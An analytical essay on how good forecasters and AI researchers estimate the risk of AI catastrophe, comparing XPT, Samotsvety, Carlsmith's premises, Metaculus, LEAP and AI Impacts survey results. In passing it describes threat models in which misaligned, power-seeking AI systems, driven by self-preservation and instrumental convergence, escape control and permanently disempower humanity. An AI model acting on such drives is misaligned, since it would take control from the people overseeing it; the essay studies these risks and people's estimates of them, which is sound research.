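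The best predictors among the superforecasters put AI extinction at 0.088%, well below even their own group's 0.38%. This could still fit the explanation that people projected their own view, even though they would then do best near the median, because the difference is only about 0.3 percentage points. If the scoring used percentage points, it would barely penalize a person at 0.088% but would penalize a person at 5% much more. If it used ratios, it would penalize an estimate four times too low as much as one four times too high, and the best predictors' very low estimates would be harder to explain this way.

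The Olympiad question shows that predicting what a crowd will forecast can differ from predicting events. A participant who foresaw that superforecasters would give a gold medal by July 2025 a 2.3% chance, and that experts would give it 8.6%, would have predicted both groups' forecasts perfectly. But the medal was won, which both groups had thought unlikely. When most people share a mistake, intersubjective accuracy rewards a participant for predicting their answers, whether or not the participant realizes those answers are wrong.

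The two measures don't strictly contradict each other, and a person's skill at predicting others might overlap a good deal with her skill at predicting events. But if short-run accuracy doesn't correlate with risk estimates, whatever the two skills share can't explain the link between intersubjective accuracy and low estimates. The explanation must be something else that good predictors of others have in common. It might be insight that the 38 questions didn't measure, or only that their own views were close to the majority's. Since they gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe, not just AI, a general habit of giving low numbers is at least as plausible as a special insight into AI.

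Until intersubjective accuracy has been compared with real accuracy on questions several years ahead, it is weak evidence about the true level of risk.

### Extreme only about the distant future

Track records can also show whether people with alarming views about AI make wild predictions about the near future. Karger and colleagues found that, in the XPT, strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for long-range questions but not for short-range ones.

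The paper offers a psychological explanation. People are careful with short-range forecasts because they could soon be proved wrong and embarrassed. With longer-range forecasts that risk is more distant, so people are freer to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. According to the paper, this would also explain why the debate changed so few minds, which would be puzzling if everyone had been updating methodically on the evidence.

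The pattern of forecasts has a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks AI is decades away from surpassing humans, and will be very dangerous once it does, should give a low probability of catastrophe for the next few years and a high one for the century. The AI experts' median estimates fit this pattern, rising steeply between 2030 and 2100. A careful forecaster who held that view could have submitted the same numbers as a careless one who ignored the lack of feedback.

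The explanation about feedback also applies to sceptics. A superforecaster who gives a very low figure for 2100 is as safe from embarrassment as an expert who gives a high one, and as free to look for arguments that favour her own side. The paper's finding that proponents misjudged other people's forecasts is better evidence that the proponents' thinking was biased, because participants could check those predictions within months. Still, the short-range result removes one easy argument for dismissing the worried participants, since they did not combine their views about 2100 with many extreme claims about the next few years.

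### Other forecasts about AI with known outcomes

The largest other set of scored AI forecasts comes from a survey that AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations of AI, ran with researchers from the AI Futures Project. Respondents forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts from 421 people, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Three-quarters gave a probability above 10% that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, but usually five years or less.

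Five questions were about benchmarks, standard tests for AI systems, which the organisers chose mainly for their relevance to automating AI research.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when forecasting began | Median forecast | Score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
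| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was good overall: almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Comparing this record with the XPT doesn't show that worried people forecast AI better, because these forecasters were predicting about one year ahead, when ChatGPT was already two years old, while XPT participants were predicting almost three years ahead, before ChatGPT existed.

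The group's forecasts were less accurate for effects outside the laboratory. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. It expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer for the benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue.

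A few questions dealt more directly with danger, asking whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how risky its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The third is debatable, because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) reviewed the survey partway through the year in *AI 2025 Forecasts* and expected the third question to have no clear answer. On these questions, at least, an unusually worried group did not predict more danger signs than appeared.

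To find out whether accuracy is linked to beliefs, researchers have to compare individuals within the survey. Epoch AI split respondents by when they expected machines to outperform humans at everything. Those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, where higher is better, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny. If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

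So people who expected powerful AI soon were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at forecasting a year of progress. This fits the near-zero correlation in the XPT, but people can expect powerful AI soon without expecting it to be dangerous. They can also forecast rapid gains on benchmarks and still think powerful AI is decades away, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. Binksmith and colleagues plot forecasts separately for respondents with different estimates of the risk, but they compare the groups' predictions rather than their accuracy.

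The survey also had few sceptics, with three-quarters of respondents putting the risk above 10%. It can show that people with high estimates can forecast AI well, but it can't reliably show whether people who put the risk at 1% forecast better or worse.

Some people well known for worrying about AI catastrophe forecast AI progress very well. The AI Futures Project is the organisation behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and people lose control of it. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third. These people study AI progress for a living, and they were competing with newsletter readers who may have spent only a few minutes on each question. The staff rankings also leave out anyone who preferred to stay anonymous. Still, the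 results show that people with high estimates of AI risk can be excellent short-range forecasters of AI. When the staff did badly, they had usually expected too much progress, and all three did worst on benchmarks that improved more slowly than they had predicted.

These ranks depend partly on when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%. People who answered later knew this. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of staff who came 41st overall, ranked 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. Cotra wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before the announcement, which makes her third place more impressive. Any study that relates these scores to beliefs about risk would have to account for when each person answered.

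LEAP, the institute's continuing panel, should eventually provide a better test, because the same people forecast both near-term progress and catastrophe. In one early result, its median expert underestimated progress. In late 2025, that expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

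The miss was small in absolute terms because, as a reader commented on the article, the test set had only 15 problems. The 14% forecast amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. Most forecasters were still too cautious, but solving a few more or fewer problems would have changed the percentage a lot.

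Group medians can hide large differences between individuals. On the same question, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, far above the median expert's 33%. If these forecasters turn out to be the most accurate, their estimates of AI catastrophe will be worth knowing, whatever the median superforecaster thinks. The institute says it plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this and see what they believe about other topics. LEAP began with 339 experts. If most of them keep answering, even a correlation of about 0.11 between accuracy and estimates of catastrophe would be statistically significant.

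More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the outcome will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91.

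## Do other groups of strong forecasters also give low estimates?

Some do, but not all. In September 2022, Samotsvety, a small team with an outstanding forecasting record, put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. In May 2023, a group of superforecasters put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%. Both groups had worked through the same long report on the subject, so the difference can't simply be due to one group not having seen the arguments.

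### Samotsvety's 25%

Samotsvety began as a team of three, Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, on the forecasting site INFER. They took three of the top four places on its leaderboard, and no superforecaster there did better. They then invited other people with strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, the public site where Good Judgment Inc. looks for new superforecasters. A few members are superforecasters. Some members joined through social connections, and Lifland acknowledged that this gave the team more effective altruists than it would have had otherwise. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they will do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.

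Eleven members answered the question about takeover, with estimates from 3% to 91.5%. To combine them, Lifland dropped the lowest and the highest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. For forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%, the odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is 0.27, or a probability of 21%. The ordinary average of the three forecasts is 28%.

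This method gives a very high forecast less influence than averaging does, so it can't explain Samotsvety's high figure. Dropping the lowest and highest forecasts, 3% and 91.5%, also made little difference, since the aggregate would be about 27% with them included.

The group's membership made more difference. Lifland calculated a separate figure of 14% for the five people who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined. If dropping extremes made as little difference to that figure, the other six must have averaged about 40%. Even the five were not complete outsiders, since several members of that kind had become more involved in the movement after joining.

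The five disagreed with their teammates about how dangerous transformative AI would be, but they did not expect it any later. They gave an 86% chance of it arriving by 2100, against 81% for the whole team of eleven. Dividing the takeover estimates by these figures gives a rough risk of takeover, if such AI arrives, of 16% for the five and 31% for the whole team.

Still, 14% is far above the 2.13% that XPT superforecasters gave for AI catastrophe by 2100. The events differ, since a takeover might leave most people alive, and Samotsvety's question also assumed that no other catastrophe came before AI capable of a takeover. But a large share of takeovers would have to leave most people alive to explain a sevenfold gap.

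Lifland thought Samotsvety's figures deserved more weight than a superforecaster average, but admitted that he was biased. Besides the INFER results, he cited two occasions when he had bet against the superforecasters. Weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they put the chance of no invasion at 84% and he put it at 55%. During the Delta wave of Covid-19, they gave a 14% chance that average daily cases would pass 140,000, and the peak was about 150,000. These cases are weak evidence, because there are only two and he picked them himself. But one superforecaster who replied to him agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because they have little incentive to study every question deeply.

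### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote the report that both groups read. It is about AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith used six premises to estimate the probability that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment Inc. $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own estimates.

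The reviewers first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge each other and other superforecasters added their judgements. Everyone could update their estimates one last time in May 2023, and the table gives the medians from that round. Each premise's probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
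|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
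| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought it more likely that people would build these systems and that alignment would be hard. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the probability that misaligned systems do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The two estimates of this are close, at 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Almost all of the disagreement is about whether such a failure would grow into permanent human disempowerment, which Carlsmith gave a 40% chance and the superforecasters 5%.

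Unlike the others, the last premise is largely a question of ethics, as Carlsmith himself pointed out. Someone may believe that AI systems will permanently take power from humans and still deny that this would be an existential catastrophe, perhaps because the systems would create something valuable. Multiplying the probabilities of the other premises gives 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. So a factor of about 2.4 in the original gap comes from a disagreement that forecasting records can't settle.

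The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. This is not necessarily a mistake, because multiplying a group's medians can give a different result from multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives 9%, 9% and 1%, which have a median of 9%.

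Breaking an event into many steps may also bias the estimate downward, because people sometimes fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened and so give each later step too low a probability. A superforecaster who pictured misaligned systems doing a trillion dollars of damage might have given disempowerment more than a 5% chance. Good Judgment asked its reviewers whether the product of their step probabilities differed from the figure they would have given directly, so the reviewers at least had this problem in mind.

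Good Judgment labelled each reviewer an AI expert or a non-expert, and there were at least ten experts and eight non-experts. Its public spreadsheet lists individual forecasts under these labels, so anyone can compare the two groups, but the groups are so small that only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance.

### What the shared reading leaves unexplained

Samotsvety and the superforecasters disagree less than their headline estimates of 25% and 1% suggest, because Samotsvety's estimate covers 30 more years and the events differ. Both groups also estimated the risk if AGI arrives by 2070, which allows a closer comparison. Samotsvety's aggregate for existential catastrophe was 38%, or 23% among the five members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists. Good Judgment's superforecasters said 6%, although their question ran to 2200.

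Samotsvety's question covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI, while the superforecasters' covered only those caused by AGI escaping human control. A catastrophe caused by human misuse of AI would therefore count only in Samotsvety's figure. Lifland said that this affected his own answer somewhat, but that he gave most weight to AI takeovers. The difference between the questions therefore explains part of the four- to sixfold gap between the estimates, but probably not all of it.

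Samotsvety had discussed the report section by section over a few weekly meetings, though some members had only skimmed it or watched Carlsmith's presentation. About five members had some expertise in AI. Good Judgment's superforecasters had read the report closely enough to review it, which counts against the idea that skilled forecasters give low estimates only because they haven't read the case for worry. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the conflicting published estimates, suggests a similar explanation. Its author suspects that people who report very low figures don't understand the problem of aligning AI, and thinks an account of the XPT by Peter McCluskey, one of its superforecasters, supports this, but concedes that the suspicion may be biased. Good Judgment's reviewers don't fit this explanation well, since they rated alignment as more difficult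 than Carlsmith did and still estimated a lower risk.

Their low estimate rested on a judgement about whether an AI system that does great damage can go on to overpower everyone. Carlsmith suggested that much of the disagreement in such cases is about how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations exist. He thought good forecasters' advantage might lie in this weighing, and that written arguments might be least able to show it there. He moved only slightly towards their view.

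Samotsvety's members disagreed widely, even though they had good records, read the same material and discussed it together. One gave 3% and another gave 91.5%. Lifland's own figure was above his team's aggregate. In a 2022 book review, he argued for a 35% chance of AI takeover by 2100, and he was then tenth on a Metaculus leaderboard that rewards forecasting on many questions. A top forecaster can therefore hold a high estimate, but Samotsvety had only eleven people, some of whom had joined through friends, so its estimates don't show how common that is.

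### The Metaculus crowd

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its figures come from a self-selected crowd with mixed track records. It has no single well-used question on AI catastrophe by 2100, but three of its questions, which use the same 10% threshold as the XPT, together imply an estimate.

In September 2025, 394 forecasters gave a combined estimate of 35% on Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018). In June 2026, 468 forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In Metaculus' list of questions that month, 329 forecasters gave a 30% chance that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, which implies about a 2.6% chance of near-extinction from AI.

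These products are rough because the 35% is nine months older than the other figures, different people answered each question, and Metaculus gives a range of 15% to 67% around the 35%. Replacing the 35% with the low or high end of that range would change the implied probability of an AI catastrophe to 4% or 17%. The implied probability has also changed considerably since the XPT results came out, when the same kind of calculation from Metaculus gave 3.99%.

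Metaculus has also published a second aggregate, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. The essay on conflicting estimates reports that the ordinary aggregate implied a 12.16% chance of the population falling by more than 95% by 2100 from all the causes in the series combined, while the weighted one implied 3.66%. This gap may be only weak evidence that better forecasters give lower estimates. The weighted aggregate had been only slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on questions with known outcomes, and its formula recalibrates forecasts as well as weighting them. Small adjustments to several probabilities can make a large difference once they are multiplied together.

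The essay also calls it puzzling that forecasters on another Metaculus question gave only a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100. The two answers are compatible, though they fit together a little awkwardly. Losing 95% of humanity would leave about 400 million people, and the figures imply that such a disaster would lead to extinction about one time in 40.

A better reason for caution is that forecasters have little to gain from careful work on questions that won't be scored until 2100. Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of the people who forecast on AI at Metaculus had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's report. If he was right, less thought went into the crowd's 9% than into Samotsvety's 25% or the superforecasters' 1%.

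### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

The most recent large comparison comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for the specialists policymakers would be most likely to consult, so their experts are a much broader group than the XPT's AI experts. The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

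Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with background data and precise rules for deciding the outcome. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-reasoned explanations. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each and the median superforecaster 90 minutes, so the superforecasters were evidently not giving quick answers, even though the questions were outside their field.

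The institute invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part, while about 7% of the roughly 4,000 specialists on its lists completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving them less weight, and made similar corrections for age, experience, employer and other traits. The results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as having thought a lot about AI before being invited.

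In the 2025 surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about AI progress, with the superforecasters expecting slightly less. By spring 2026, the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on some important questions. The eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

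These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they don't imply even odds of AGI by 2050. An expert with the median answers gives it an 80% × 50% = 40% chance by 2050, and would not reach even odds until about 2057. As of June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system much sooner, in February 2033, but their question used a different definition and didn't require a panel of specialists to agree.

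The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on a narrower measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human at least eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. A low estimate of AI risk in 2026 therefore can't be explained by superforecasters as a group expecting slower progress than experts do.

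In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of AI catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
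|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the estimate is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Panel members generally agreed that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules first. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

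The institute's article directly compares experts and superforecasters on a much smaller harm, an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it happens by 2035. They most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

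So superforecasters don't give low estimates for every question about AI going wrong. They were at least as worried as experts about a serious accident or attack, even though 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, against 58% of experts. The Good Judgment review found a similar pattern: superforecasters gave misaligned AI a substantial chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage but very little chance of taking over afterwards. Superforecasters may be sceptical mainly about how often an event that kills 50 people grows into one that kills 800 million.

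### Why LEAP's estimates don't show a change since 2022

The AI experts in the XPT gave a median of 12% for AI catastrophe by 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 10% under rapid progress. The XPT estimate covers every speed at which AI might progress, but the LEAP estimate applies only if progress to 2030 is rapid, which most forecasters don't take for granted. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

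Suppose Priya always thinks the risk is 2% if progress is slow, 5% if it is moderate and 10% if it is rapid. In 2022 she gives these scenarios probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Her overall estimate is

0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 3.7%.

By 2026, she has seen new models and changed the probabilities to 20%, 40% and 40%. Her overall estimate rises by 2.7 percentage points to 6.4%, although she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous any scenario would be. Subtracting her 2022 figure from her 2026 answer for rapid progress would instead give a rise of 6.3 points, and using her answer for slow progress would give a fall of 1.7 points.

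Combining LEAP's conditional estimates into an overall one requires the panel's probability for each scenario, which the institute's 2025 results seem to provide. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer, and a 28% chance to a slow one. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, these probabilities would put the overall risk by 2100 between about 4% and 8%.

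But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked people to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030, so the weights may not be the forecasters' own probabilities for the scenarios. A forecaster who is certain that 2030 will fall on the border between slow and moderate progress might expect the panel to split evenly and answer 50% for each, even though she has no doubt about how AI will progress. The institute later corrected its wording to match the question, but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

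Sources also disagree about what the slow scenario describes. *A major flaw (2025)* argues that even this scenario, as the institute described it in 2025, had AI close to AGI by 2030. Murphy and colleagues describe it as one in which progress levels off near current capabilities. On the first reading, the 2% is an estimate of the risk in a world where AI is close to AGI by 2030, and the estimate might be different for a world in which progress stalled.

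Even with perfect weights, the comparison would be between different people. The XPT's AI experts signed up for a long tournament about existential risk, while LEAP's experts agreed to a monthly survey about AI in general. To find out whether either group has changed its mind, the institute would have to ask the same people the XPT's question again.

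## Do people who know more about AI give higher estimates?

People who have studied the arguments about AI risk tend to give somewhat higher estimates than people who haven't. There is little evidence that people who know how to build AI also give higher estimates. The differences within each survey are mostly small. Every survey also compares different people at one time, so some people may have learned more because they were already worried.

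### Machine learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest surveys of people who publish research on AI. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), went to everyone the researchers could reach who had published the year before at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working email addresses. The respondents know machine learning well, but the survey did not select them for knowledge of AI safety.

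For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Most respondents also received one of three questions that addressed extinction or severe disempowerment more directly.

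| Cause and period in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is odd because the median for extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered each question, so no individual was being inconsistent. But if a change of wording can move the median by five points, a difference of that size between two groups of researchers is weak evidence that their views differ.

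Small differences in the answers can also make these medians jump, because many people give round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged only from 41% to 51% across the three questions, but the median moves to 10% once that share passes half.

Because of this, the doubling of the median in the fourth survey probably means that researchers had become somewhat more worried, not twice as worried. They answered the survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article in Portfolio, reports that about 10% of the 19,874 people invited responded and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them. On the question in the first row of the table, the median rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents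 gave at least 10%.

Researchers' views about timing have changed much more than their views about risk. In the 2022 survey, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. ChatGPT was released between the first two surveys, but the median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment didn't change between them, and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The surveys reached different people each year, but Grace and colleagues found that adding four new publication venues in 2023 made little difference to the answers. Researchers as a group seem to have learned that AI was progressing faster than they had thought without concluding that it was more dangerous.

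Critics have questioned whether the respondents are typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. The organisers had tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in the invitations and offering $50 for taking part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but the organisers could only compare characteristics they could look up, which did not include how worried the 85% who didn't respond were.

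The survey probably also reaches too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to, as Portfolio notes. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade Research, the non-profit that conducted the interviews, found people through its own contacts and spoke to a disproportionate number of safety staff. The interviews therefore show only that some people who know these systems very well give high estimates.

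Attitudes may have shifted again since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey that found more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of survey respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. But the two questions differ, and neither measures how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could think that is reason enough to slow down.

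### Does thinking about the question go with a higher estimate?

The 2023 survey also asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about this "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median estimate of 9% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, while those who had thought about it only a little gave 5%.

In the survey's preprint, the apparently much larger effect on the question with five outcomes depends on a figure of 71% that can't be right. According to one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. (The preprint uses "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" interchangeably.) But elsewhere the preprint gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, so no more than half of either group can have answered 10% or more.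 The table also doesn't fit the overall result. Of the 2,704 people who answered, 38% (about 1,030) gave at least 10%. The table's figures would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving fewer than 30 among the roughly 970 respondents who fell between the two groups.

The most likely explanation is that two numbers in the table are swapped. The table also shows 41% of the people who had thought a lot putting at least 10% on an extremely good outcome, even though their median for that outcome was 15%. Swapping the 41% and the 71% fixes both problems and gives a sensible result for the people in between.

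| Thought given to the subject | People | Put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 621 | 34% |
| In between (calculated) | about 970 | 37% |
| A lot | 1,113 | 41% (printed as 71%) |

On these corrected figures, the top and bottom groups differ by seven percentage points. With so many respondents, this gap would rarely arise by chance, but it is small. People who had thought more were also slightly more likely to expect an extremely good outcome (71% against 68%). They may just have taken the idea of extreme change, good or bad, more seriously.

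Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about a subject because it worries them. Even a small effect of this kind would be enough to explain the result. If thinking about AI never changed anyone's estimate, the corrected figures would still appear as long as 44% of the researchers who gave at least 10% had gone on to think a lot about the subject, compared with 39% of the others. It would be surprising if worry didn't increase people's interest by at least that much.

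Researchers' estimates varied about as much with where they had studied as with how much they had thought about the issue. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10% among those with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 5% among those with degrees from North America and Europe. A difference in knowledge of AI seems unlikely to explain this, since all of them had published at the same few venues.

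### Familiarity with AI safety

Whether someone has thought about a subject is a vague measure of how much they know about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes an attempt to measure knowledge of AI safety more directly. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. About 10% of the people he emailed responded. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

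Four of the terms came from ordinary machine learning, such as logistic regression. The other four came from AI safety:

- the alignment problem, or how to avoid building misaligned systems;
- scalable oversight, or ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors;
- instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival;
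- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

Many respondents didn't know the safety terms. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it fairly well or better. (The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which doesn't match the results.) Respondents rated their familiarity with the terms, so these figures may understate how many know the ideas. About half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence.

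Field measured concern by how far people agreed with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and didn't ask for probabilities. Field stresses in his conclusion that people who knew more about instrumental convergence agreed with this statement less, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.05 to −0.40.

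In the paper, only 15% of people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The difference is probably real, but the 15% amounts to about four people out of 26. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap in a sample this small.

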